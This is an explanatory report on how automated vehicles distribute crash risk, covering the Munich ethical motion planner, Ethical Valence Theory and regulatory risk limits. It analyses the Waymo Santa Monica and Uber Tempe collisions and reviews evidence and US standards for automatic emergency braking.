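Under the last and most contentious principle, the planner discounts part, but never all, of a person's risk if they break a traffic rule, drive a heavy vehicle or have more room to avoid the collision. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of a car because they know it will stop. They concede that a careless pedestrian differs from one running for their life, but the software cannot tell them apart.

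### When the principles disagree

Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist while a van approaches. The car can pass close to the cyclist, or pass wide and come nearer to the van. The table gives invented risks in units of 1 in 100,000.

| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 0 |
| Passenger | 0 | 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 |
| Van driver | 0 | 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 |
| Total risk | 3.2 | 4.0 |
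| Highest individual risk | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Minimising total risk favours the close pass, while equality and protecting the worst-off person both favour the wide one, whether "worst-off" means the person with the highest risk or the one who could suffer the greatest harm.

The planner's choice also depends on the exponent γ, which looks like a technical setting but can decide whether the cyclist or the passenger is exposed. The first two terms involve risks of a few in 100,000, whereas the worst-off term involves harms such as 0.8 and would far outweigh them if γ were 1. A larger γ shrinks the worst-off term. If the weights are 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off, and nothing else differs, the car passes wide when γ is below about 58 and close when it is above.

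No principle is safe to use alone. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a dissertation on the same planner, gives an example for equality. Used alone, that principle would favor certain harm of the greatest possible severity to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one, because the first option treats both people the same.

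### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios from American, European and Chinese roads, some taken from recorded traffic and others built by hand to be dangerous. They compared this ethical planner with a "selfish" version that considered only the car's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. They weighted its principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users did not react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks from each version, the ethical planner's risks to its own car were similar to the selfish version's, but its risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower.

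In the dissertation, Geisslinger took the weights from an online survey of 247 people who chose between ways of distributing risk. The example above uses rounded versions of these weights. The table gives the total estimated harm from all crashes in the 2,000 scenarios.

| Version | Own car | All others | Pedestrians and cyclists (part of "all others") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
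| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish version, the survey-weighted planner cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half and raised harm to its own car by about 6%. But a planner that minimised total risk protected pedestrians and cyclists nearly as well and did better overall. Most of the benefit came from counting other people's risk at all, and the extra fairness terms added little.

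The version that followed only the worst-off principle did more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish version. The principle ignores probability, so a car following it can accept a likely crash to avoid a very unlikely one that is only slightly more severe. However, the totals come from few crashes, in scenarios chosen to be hard. Other road users in these scenarios never brake for the car, which makes it difficult to predict how the versions would rank in real traffic.

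Geisslinger also varied the maximum acceptable risk. A limit of 1 in 100,000 reduced total harm from 15.21, with no limit, to 12.00, but a limit of 1 in a million raised it to 12.73, probably because a hesitant car gets hit when nobody else reacts. Real drivers usually react, but a very strict limit can still make a car stop where stopping is dangerous.

These results all come from simulation. A university press release on Presseportal announced road tests with a research vehicle, EDGAR. *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering* (Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) has since reported an experimental test of a risk-based system. That system steers around pedestrians in emergencies, and the test leaves open how to divide risk on a normal trip. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can minimise risk from any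 road user's point of view, since the same manoeuvre carries different risks for each.

Li and Okhrin's *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) reused the Munich harm model and the first three principles in a program that learned to drive by trial and error. The program was trained on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes, with a cap on its ethical cost, and tested in simulation on 75 new ones. Under the strictest cap, the average risk to others was 0.071, compared with 0.099 for a selfish version and 0.398 for one trained without any ethical cost. The car's own risk was also lower than the selfish version's, at 0.029 against 0.041, and Li and Okhrin infer that protecting others also protects the car. Under the loosest cap, however, the selfish version had the lower risk to itself, at 0.025 against 0.031. Both differences in the car's own risk are smaller than the spread in the results.

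### Claims instead of totals

In the overtaking example, the close pass has the lower total risk only because the total for the wide pass combines the van driver's risk and the passenger's. Each of them faces less risk in the wide pass than the cyclist would in the close pass. Some philosophers object to adding risks across people, since nobody experiences the sum.

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) builds this objection into Ethical Valence Theory. Every road user has a claim on the car not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each also has a "valence", a weight that reflects how much priority society gives to people in that position, such as pedestrians or the car's own passengers. The car responds to the strongest claims and does not add up different people's claims. In the example, if the cyclist and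 passenger have equal valences, the car passes wide because the cyclist's possible harm of 0.8 outweighs the passenger's 0.3.

The theory also allows the car some loyalty to its passengers. *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) describes a case where this might matter. A driverless car is waiting at a crosswalk when a distracted driver approaches from behind. If the driverless car pulls aside, the other car may hit a pedestrian. A car that minimised total harm would stay and take the impact if that saved the pedestrian's life, even if it paralysed its own passenger. Goodall thinks most people would find that unacceptable, and American common law does not generally require people to rescue strangers.

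Refusing to add claims together also has a drawback. If the wide pass put a hundred people at a risk of 2.4 each, the cyclist's claim would still be the strongest, and the car would expose all hundred to spare one person a risk of 3.2. The valences could also be abused, because Evans and colleagues let designers decide what goes into them and mention age and profession as possibilities. They do note that the German ethics commission's rules would exclude most personal features.

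In a later statement of the theory, *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), Evans, de Moura and colleagues hold that a car can normally satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, and that claims compete only in abnormal situations such as an unavoidable collision or a risky manoeuvre. This conflicts with Goodall and Himmelreich, who find moral choices in nearly all driving. Evans and colleagues are right about most trips if the claim to safety is only a claim not to be hit. But if it includes a claim not to be exposed to risk for someone else's convenience, no moving car can fully satisfy it, and across a large fleet some of those small risks lead to injuries.

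### Who sets the acceptable risk

Geisslinger and colleagues did not set a maximum acceptable risk, which they think society should agree on. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that no path is best under every risk measure and limit. For example, judging paths by their worst case can favour a different one from allowing a collision probability of up to 1 in 1,000.

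*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023) tries to set a figure for maximum acceptable risk by comparing driverless cars with other kinds of transport. It borrows the method from drug approval, where regulators weigh a medicine's risks against its benefits. The analogy is imperfect because a patient who takes a drug gets both the risk and the benefit, while a cyclist overtaken by a driverless taxi gets only the risk.

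The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in every 10 million hours, based on current accident data. At an average of 50 km/h, that is one death per 500 million km. The regulation also forbids manufacturers from prioritizing the protection of people inside the car over that of people outside, which would rule out the selfish planner.

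Engineers cannot copy the European figure into a planner, because the figure covers an hour of driving and the planner's limit covers one path. A car that made ten separate manoeuvres an hour, each at the limit of 1 in 100,000 that worked best in Geisslinger's simulations, would cause a serious injury about every 10,000 hours. Even if only one in a hundred of the injured died, the death rate would be ten times the European figure.

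The figure is also slow to verify. To be 95% confident of meeting it, a company would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death, which would take 1,000 cars running 20 hours a day about four years.

Britain has a qualitative safety standard for driverless vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles, which must aim for the vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and for their use to make roads safer. Careful and competent driving is a higher standard than average driving, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. The government began gathering evidence for the statement in June 2025.

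A car that is safe enough on motorways could meet the European figure even if it drove badly near schools. Regulators can apply the British standard to a car's driving at a particular place and time, but experts may disagree about what a careful driver would have done. The two approaches overlap somewhat, since the EU also lets manufacturers use data on careful and competent human driving.

### The Santa Monica collision

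At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. The empty taxi was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but its front right corner hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

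Waymo said the taxi had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph, so if the model is right, the software's faster reaction probably spared her a worse injury.

But the comparison puts the human driver in a car already doing 17 mph, so it tests reactions and not the choice of speed. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into that earlier choice, to examine whether the taxi showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, with children and other vulnerable people nearby. The speed limit where the collision happened was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet before, roughly two seconds'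 drive.

A slightly lower speed might have prevented the collision. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the drop in the square of its speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph is a drop of 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph is a drop of 15² = 225. A car that began braking at the same spot at 15 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching her.

Driving more slowly would have cost very little. Covering 100 metres at 12 mph instead of 17 takes about 5.5 seconds longer. Goodall cites the US Department of Transportation's 2015 values of $13.30 for an hour of a person's time and $9.4 million for preventing a death. At those rates the delay costs about 2 cents per person, which is worth paying if slowing down lowers the chance of a death by more than about 1 in 460 million. The taxi had no passengers, so slowing down would have delayed only any drivers behind it.

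A careful and competent driver would probably have slowed down, whatever the posted limit, on seeing a school at that time of day and a line of stopped cars with children getting out. Defenders of the car can reply that after any collision it is easy to name a lower speed that would have prevented it, but these warning signs were visible beforehand. Waymo's good overall safety record counts towards a target like the EU's, but it doesn't show that the car drove carefully enough here.

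The Munich planner might not have slowed down either, because it adds up risks only for road users it has detected, and it would not have counted the girl until she came out from between the cars. Once she appeared, the responsibility principle could have discounted her risk if the software treated crossing there as a breach of the rules. To drive past a school as a careful person does, a planner would also have to assign some probability to children it cannot see.

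## The one-second delay in Uber's fatal crash of 2018

Uber was testing its own automated driving system on public roads when one of its cars, a Volvo SUV, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about 10 pm, away from any crosswalk. Unlike the girl in Santa Monica, who was hidden until she came out from between two cars, Herzberg was within range of the car's sensors for 5.6 seconds before it hit her at 39 mph. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed, but she did not brake until after the impact.

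The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a rule that made the car wait one second before any emergency braking. Uber had added the rule because it feared false alarms.

### What the software registered

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its class (vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other") and its tracking history, the record of where it had been. The class usually came with a typical goal, such as continuing along a lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the history and treated the object as new.

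This was a serious flaw, because detecting sideways movement requires comparing positions over time. Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it lost the evidence that she was walking across the road.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
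| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of these predictions put her in the SUV's path, so the SUV continued at about 44 mph. The software then planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

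Uber's system never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because she was not at a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path only by extrapolating from her movement, and only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Yet Uber trained its human operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

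An early and correct prediction would have made emergency braking unnecessary. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the SUV was 243 feet (74 metres) away and travelling at 44.8 mph. Fairly ordinary braking, at a steady rate of about 2.7 metres per second squared (m/s²), would have stopped it in that distance. To brake in time, the software only needed to establish that something was moving towards the SUV's lane, but Uber's design made that judgement depend on telling a cyclist from a pedestrian.

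### Two rules that kept the brakes off

Uber defined an emergency as one in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a lurch. Under a limit of 5 m/s³, braking can increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

When the software detected an emergency, it began what Uber called "action suppression", withholding braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* described an alert at that point, but the NTSB's final report explicitly states that there was none.

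If the hazard was still there after the one-second delay, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation. It would not use maximum braking just to make a collision less severe.

Together, the two rules were stricter than either looks alone. Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency only if the car could not escape it within its braking limits. A second later, the car would be closer to the hazard and even less able to stop. Unless the other road user moved away or the first estimate was wrong, the car would therefore not brake hard. This left it with almost no automatic emergency braking for a real hazard that stayed in its path. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of 2018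 stated that, according to Uber, emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report corrected the details, but the practical effect was much the same.

In Tempe, suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. The SUV slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph during that second, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn. The alert then sounded. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

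The second rule made little difference in this crash, because braking at 7 m/s² for the last 0.2 seconds would have taken only about 3 mph off the SUV's speed. As a general policy, however, it is harder to defend than the delay. It kept the car from braking hard when the evidence of a hazard was strongest, because it applied only after the software had spent a second checking, and a hazard that was still there was more likely to be real than at the start. This weakens the possible defense that an object which suddenly appears too close to avoid is more likely than most to be a sensor error.

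### What braking could have achieved

The recorded speeds imply that the SUV was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact when the software registered the emergency. The table shows how fast it would have been going when it reached Herzberg if it had started braking at that moment. All rows except the last are idealised calculations, not the NTSB's figures. They assume steady braking in a straight line, and the first two also assume that the brakes reach full strength instantly.

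| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching her |
|---|---|
| 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²), the most the SUV could manage | Stops about 1.6 metres short |
| 7 m/s², Uber's limit | 17 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 5 m/s³, as in Uber's design | 35 mph |
| What happened | 39 mph |

The Tempe police calculated the 0.92 g figure, which is the average braking the SUV could achieve on that stretch of road. Stopping in 22.3 metres would have taken about 8.4 m/s². The SUV could brake that hard, but the software's limit was lower. Even a slight lag in the brakes would have used up the SUV's thin margin, since a car at 43 mph covers 1.9 metres in a tenth of a second.

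The jerk limit mattered more than the delay. If Uber had removed action suppression and allowed braking to soften a crash, but kept the limit of 5 m/s³, the SUV would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, because it would not have had time to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². Also raising the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, as Uber later did, would have reduced the impact speed to 23 mph. An impact at 23 mph has about a third of the kinetic energy of one at 39 mph.

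The calculation assumes Herzberg was standing still in the SUV's path, but she was walking out of it. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have delayed the SUV's arrival by about 0.4 seconds, which might have let her get clear.

The SUV came with a collision warning and an automatic brake that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. After the crash, Volvo simulated how they would have performed, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brake came on at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the 20 variations, the SUV missed her because braking gave her enough time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

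Volvo was testing its own product and made generous assumptions in its simulation, including that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at constant speed. The system was also designed to work with pedestrians only at speeds of up to 43 mph, slightly below the SUV's speed, and to slow the vehicle by at most 28 mph. Even with that reduction, the SUV would have hit the pedestrian at around 15 mph, unless she had already got clear.

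Still, there is independent support for the general result. Thatcham Research, in Britain, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. Volvo's simulated brake came on only 0.2 seconds before the moment when Uber's software registered an emergency, so most of the difference between the two systems lay in what they did next. (The standards that such brakes must meet in ordinary cars come later.)

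### Uber's reasons and its later changes

Uber told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression because false alarms might make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The fear was reasonable. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind, though the records do not show whether the Uber car had braked needlessly.

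The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable, since a system under development will make mistakes. It objected to combining the delay with a rule against braking for a crash that braking could only soften, and to the lack of other protection. As far as the NTSB describes them, the rules also did not distinguish between a road with a lorry close behind and an empty one, although a needless stop is much less dangerous on the empty road.

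Uber also had technical reasons for switching off Volvo's brake. Both companies said their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no way to choose between competing commands from the two companies' systems. Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash by moving its radars to a different frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system would take priority.

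When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had made several other changes:

- It had removed action suppression, after first trying shorter delays.
- The car would now brake in an emergency even if it could only reduce the severity of a crash.
- The jerk limit had risen from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- The software kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.

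Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of the software. The company reported that this version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The result is encouraging, but Uber already knew this crash in detail, and the test cannot show how the software would handle a different one.

Uber also reported that false alarms had not increased since it removed the delay. But it had improved the software in other ways at the same time, and the new tests took place on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, whereas the Tempe cars had driven at up to 45 mph. A car needs less than a third of the distance to stop at 25 mph than at 45 mph, so the software has less road ahead to assess and fewer occasions to brake hard. The result shows that the delay was unnecessary for that car on that loop,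 but not how many false alarms the 2018 software would have produced in Tempe without it.

### The operator as backup

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to deal with emergencies. Operators had to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over if a collision was about to happen.

Under the threshold formula, the software's braking threshold should depend on how reliable the operator is. If an operator would catch 99 out of 100 real hazards, the car's own braking prevents little extra harm. In the earlier example, M (the harm of a miss) then falls from 99 to about 1 and the threshold rises from 1% to about 50%, so it makes sense for the car to brake less readily. If operators miss a third of the hazards, M is 33 and the threshold drops to about 3%. Uber's caution about false alarms was therefore justified only to the extent that its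 operators were paying attention.

On the night of the crash, a camera facing the operator showed that she spent 34% of the time the SUV was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the SUV hit Herzberg one lap later. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before impact. The final look began six seconds before impact and ended about one second before it. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

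The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It estimated that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. Street lighting was adequate and nothing blocked the view.

Decades of research have shown that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB calls the resulting loss of attention automation complacency, and notes that it worsens as the machine improves. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, this operator had completed it 73 times and had spent 152 hours in autonomous mode. She would have learned from nearly all of that experience that the car could drive without her help.

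The design made her job even harder. An operator who saw a pedestrian ahead had to guess whether the software was about to brake. During action suppression, the software delayed braking, in effect leaving the operator to respond without alerting her. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late to help much. Volvo's warning, at 2.5 seconds, would have sounded while she was still looking down and might have made her look up earlier.

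Uber had also reduced human supervision of its test cars. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. A second person could have spotted a hazard, and would have made it harder for the operator to watch television. Under the formula, removing that person was a reason to set the software to brake more readily.

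Uber could have used the camera recordings to check how attentive its operators were, but supervisors rarely reviewed them. The company knew that some operators got distracted, because it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of this operator before the crash. Uber's self-driving division also had no dedicated safety manager for its road tests. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

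The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight, Arizona's light regulation of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging app on her company phone while the television programme played on a second phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that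 her one job was to keep her eyes on the road.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly when a self-driving car endangers others. In this case, a driver who was watching would have had at least two seconds, so an instant response was not necessary. It was less reasonable to expect hours of unbroken attention to a car that almost never needed help. Vasquez broke a clear rule and bears some responsibility, but Uber chose to make one person's attention the main protection against a hazard its software was not built to handle.

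The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, and that the regulators check whether the safeguards in the assessment are adequate. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still lists the lack of federal risk-management requirements for such tests as a safety problem.

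## When a car should brake without its driver

The Volvo system that Uber switched off was automatic emergency braking (AEB), which almost every new American car now has. A person does all the driving, and AEB brakes only if that person seems about to hit something. It therefore has to determine whether there is an obstacle ahead and whether the driver is already responding to it.

### From warning to braking

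An AEB system uses cameras, radar or both to find vehicles and pedestrians ahead. It calculates the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 50 km/h, 28 metres behind a stationary car, will hit it in about 2 seconds. If the car in front is moving at 40 km/h, the gap closes at only 10 km/h and the time to collision is about 10 seconds.

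Drivers often get close to the car ahead just before they change lanes, so a short time to collision does not prove that a crash is coming. But as the time shrinks, the driver has fewer ways to avoid a crash, and one becomes more likely unless the system acts. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 rule that makes AEB compulsory, describes the system's response. The system first warns the driver. If the driver does not react, it applies the brakes, and if the driver brakes too gently, it adds force.

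The threshold formula explains why the warning comes first. In the earlier example, a needless stop had a loss of 1 and a miss had a loss of 99. Suppose a needless warning has a loss of only 0.1, and half of drivers respond to a warning in time. Considered alone, the warning reduces the average loss by 49.5 when the hazard is real, so the system should warn once the probability of a crash exceeds 0.1/(0.1 + 49.5), or about 0.2%. The brake is needed only for the drivers who don't respond, so its M is also 49.5 and its threshold is 1/(1 + 49.5), or about 2%, roughly ten times the warning threshold.

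Timing is harder at higher speeds. A car that brakes at 9 m/s² must start at least 0.8 seconds before it would hit a stationary car at 50 km/h, 1.2 seconds before at 80 km/h and 1.5 seconds before at 100 km/h. A driver who swerves instead needs about 0.9 seconds at any of these speeds, if moving 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s² is enough to get past. At 50 km/h the system can therefore wait until it is too late to swerve. At 80 km/h it has to brake about a third of a second before the last moment for swerving, and at 100 km/h about two-thirds of a second before, when some drivers would still have swerved. These figures are idealised, but they explain much of the dispute over how well AEB should have to perform.

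### What braking adds to a warning

Carmakers sold some cars with only a warning and others with a warning and automatic braking, which gave researchers a rare chance to compare the two using crash records. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an early comparison, *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes*. It reports that rear-end crashes with injuries were 42% less frequent among cars with both features and 6% less frequent among cars with only a warning, though the 6% reduction was not statistically significant.

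*Latest Study Confirms Value of Automatic Braking Systems* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2018) reports later figures from Jessica Cicchino of IIHS that are more favourable to warnings.

| Reduction in front-to-rear crashes | Warning alone | Warning and braking |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 27% | 50% |
| Crashes with injuries | 20% | 56% |

For every 100 injury crashes among cars with neither a warning nor automatic braking, cars with only a warning would have 80 and cars with both would have 44. On these figures, adding automatic braking to a warning prevents almost half of the remaining injury crashes, partly because braking can make a crash less severe even when it comes too late to prevent it.

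Carmakers often sold these features in packages with other safety equipment, and people who pay extra for safety may drive more carefully, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the features. *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking* (Cicchino, 2018) used identification numbers supplied by General Motors to establish which cars had the features, but differences between buyers could still affect its results.

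The largest body of evidence comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, run by the non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *PARTS partnering to advance traffic safety* (2025) linked equipment records for model years 2015 to 2023 to police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Cars with AEB had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and the reduction grew from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models. Braking for pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by only 9%. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* includes cyclists and wheelchair users in this group.

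Heavy trucks are an exception to the advantage of automatic braking over warnings. Eric Teoh of IIHS looked at about 2,000 crashes over more than 2 billion miles of truck driving. Warnings cut rear-end crashes by 44%, while AEB cut them by 41%, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. In the crashes that still happened, either system cut the truck's speed by more than half before impact, according to IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too*. Perhaps professional drivers respond to warnings more reliably than other people do, which would leave fewer crashes for automatic braking to prevent. The trucking companies also used different systems, so differences between the companies may explain some of the result.

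### What drivers may lose

An automatic brake that usually works could make drivers less able to cope when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) examined this problem in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As machines took over more of a task, people and machines together performed better in routine conditions, and people's workload tended to fall. But people also understood less of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the machine selected actions rather than only analysing information.

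In the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues, a signal that tells the driver to brake already selects an action. If the finding carries over to cars, a warning to brake should cause some of the loss too, so the finding is not a case for warnings over brakes.

The finding also fits Uber's test cars better than it fits AEB. Uber's operator had almost nothing to do for hours, whereas a driver with AEB still steers and brakes throughout the trip and may go years without an intervention. If some drivers pay less attention because they trust the brake, the crash figures already include the effect. The meta-analysis sorted results by statistical significance and did not estimate their size, so it can't show how large the loss would be.

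### Phantom braking

Drivers call a needless automatic stop "phantom braking". Its main danger is a collision from behind, which crash studies will miss if they count only the collisions that automatic emergency braking (AEB) is meant to prevent.

Cicchino also counted crashes in which the equipped car was hit from behind. In the version of the IIHS study published in 2017, cars with a warning and automatic braking were 20% more likely than unequipped cars to be hit this way, while cars with only a warning were 13% less likely. Needless stops may explain part of the increase, but so may successful ones, because a car that stops just short of the one in front leaves less room for the driver behind. On average, a car is the front vehicle in a rear-end crash about as often as it is the rear one. A 50% fall in crashes where the car hits the one in front and a 20% rise in crashes where it is hit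 from behind would therefore still reduce its total involvement in rear-end crashes by about 15%, but would shift some of the risk to people in a different position on the road.

This also complicates the PARTS method. Researchers rarely know how far each car has travelled, so MITRE's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) uses "quasi-induced exposure", which estimates how much the cars are on the road from the number of crashes that the system should not affect. Researchers often choose crashes in which another driver hits the car from behind. If AEB itself makes those crashes 20% more frequent, a true reduction of 50% in the crashes it targets would look like 58%, and the added crashes would not count against it.

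Federal investigators learn about phantom braking mainly from complaints. In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that they had braked with no obstacle in the road. Some had stopped completely in a travel lane. The investigation was still active in November 2026, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. Truckers have told regulators that the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a bend can set off the brakes.

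Both cars and trucks have this problem. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating about 1.7 million Honda cars after 278 complaints of needless braking, and in 2024 it upgraded the investigation and widened it to about 3 million. The initial count was about one complaint for every 6,000 cars, but that is a poor measure of how often the cars braked needlessly. Most drivers who experience a false alarm never write to a regulator, and some who do may have missed a real hazard and mistaken a necessary stop for a needless one.

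### The American standard

Until now the US has relied on a voluntary commitment, made by 20 carmakers in 2016, to put AEB on at least 95% of their cars and light trucks. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they met the final deadline this year. The standard was low, since a system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. NHTSA notes that the vast majority of crashes that kill or injure people happen above 25 mph.

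The 2024 rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), requires much more. It covers vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds when loaded, and in its tests the car must not touch the obstacle. The table lists the tests with another vehicle ahead, taken from eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

| Vehicle ahead | Speed of the car, no driver braking | Speed of the car, driver also brakes |
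|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Same speed, then brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

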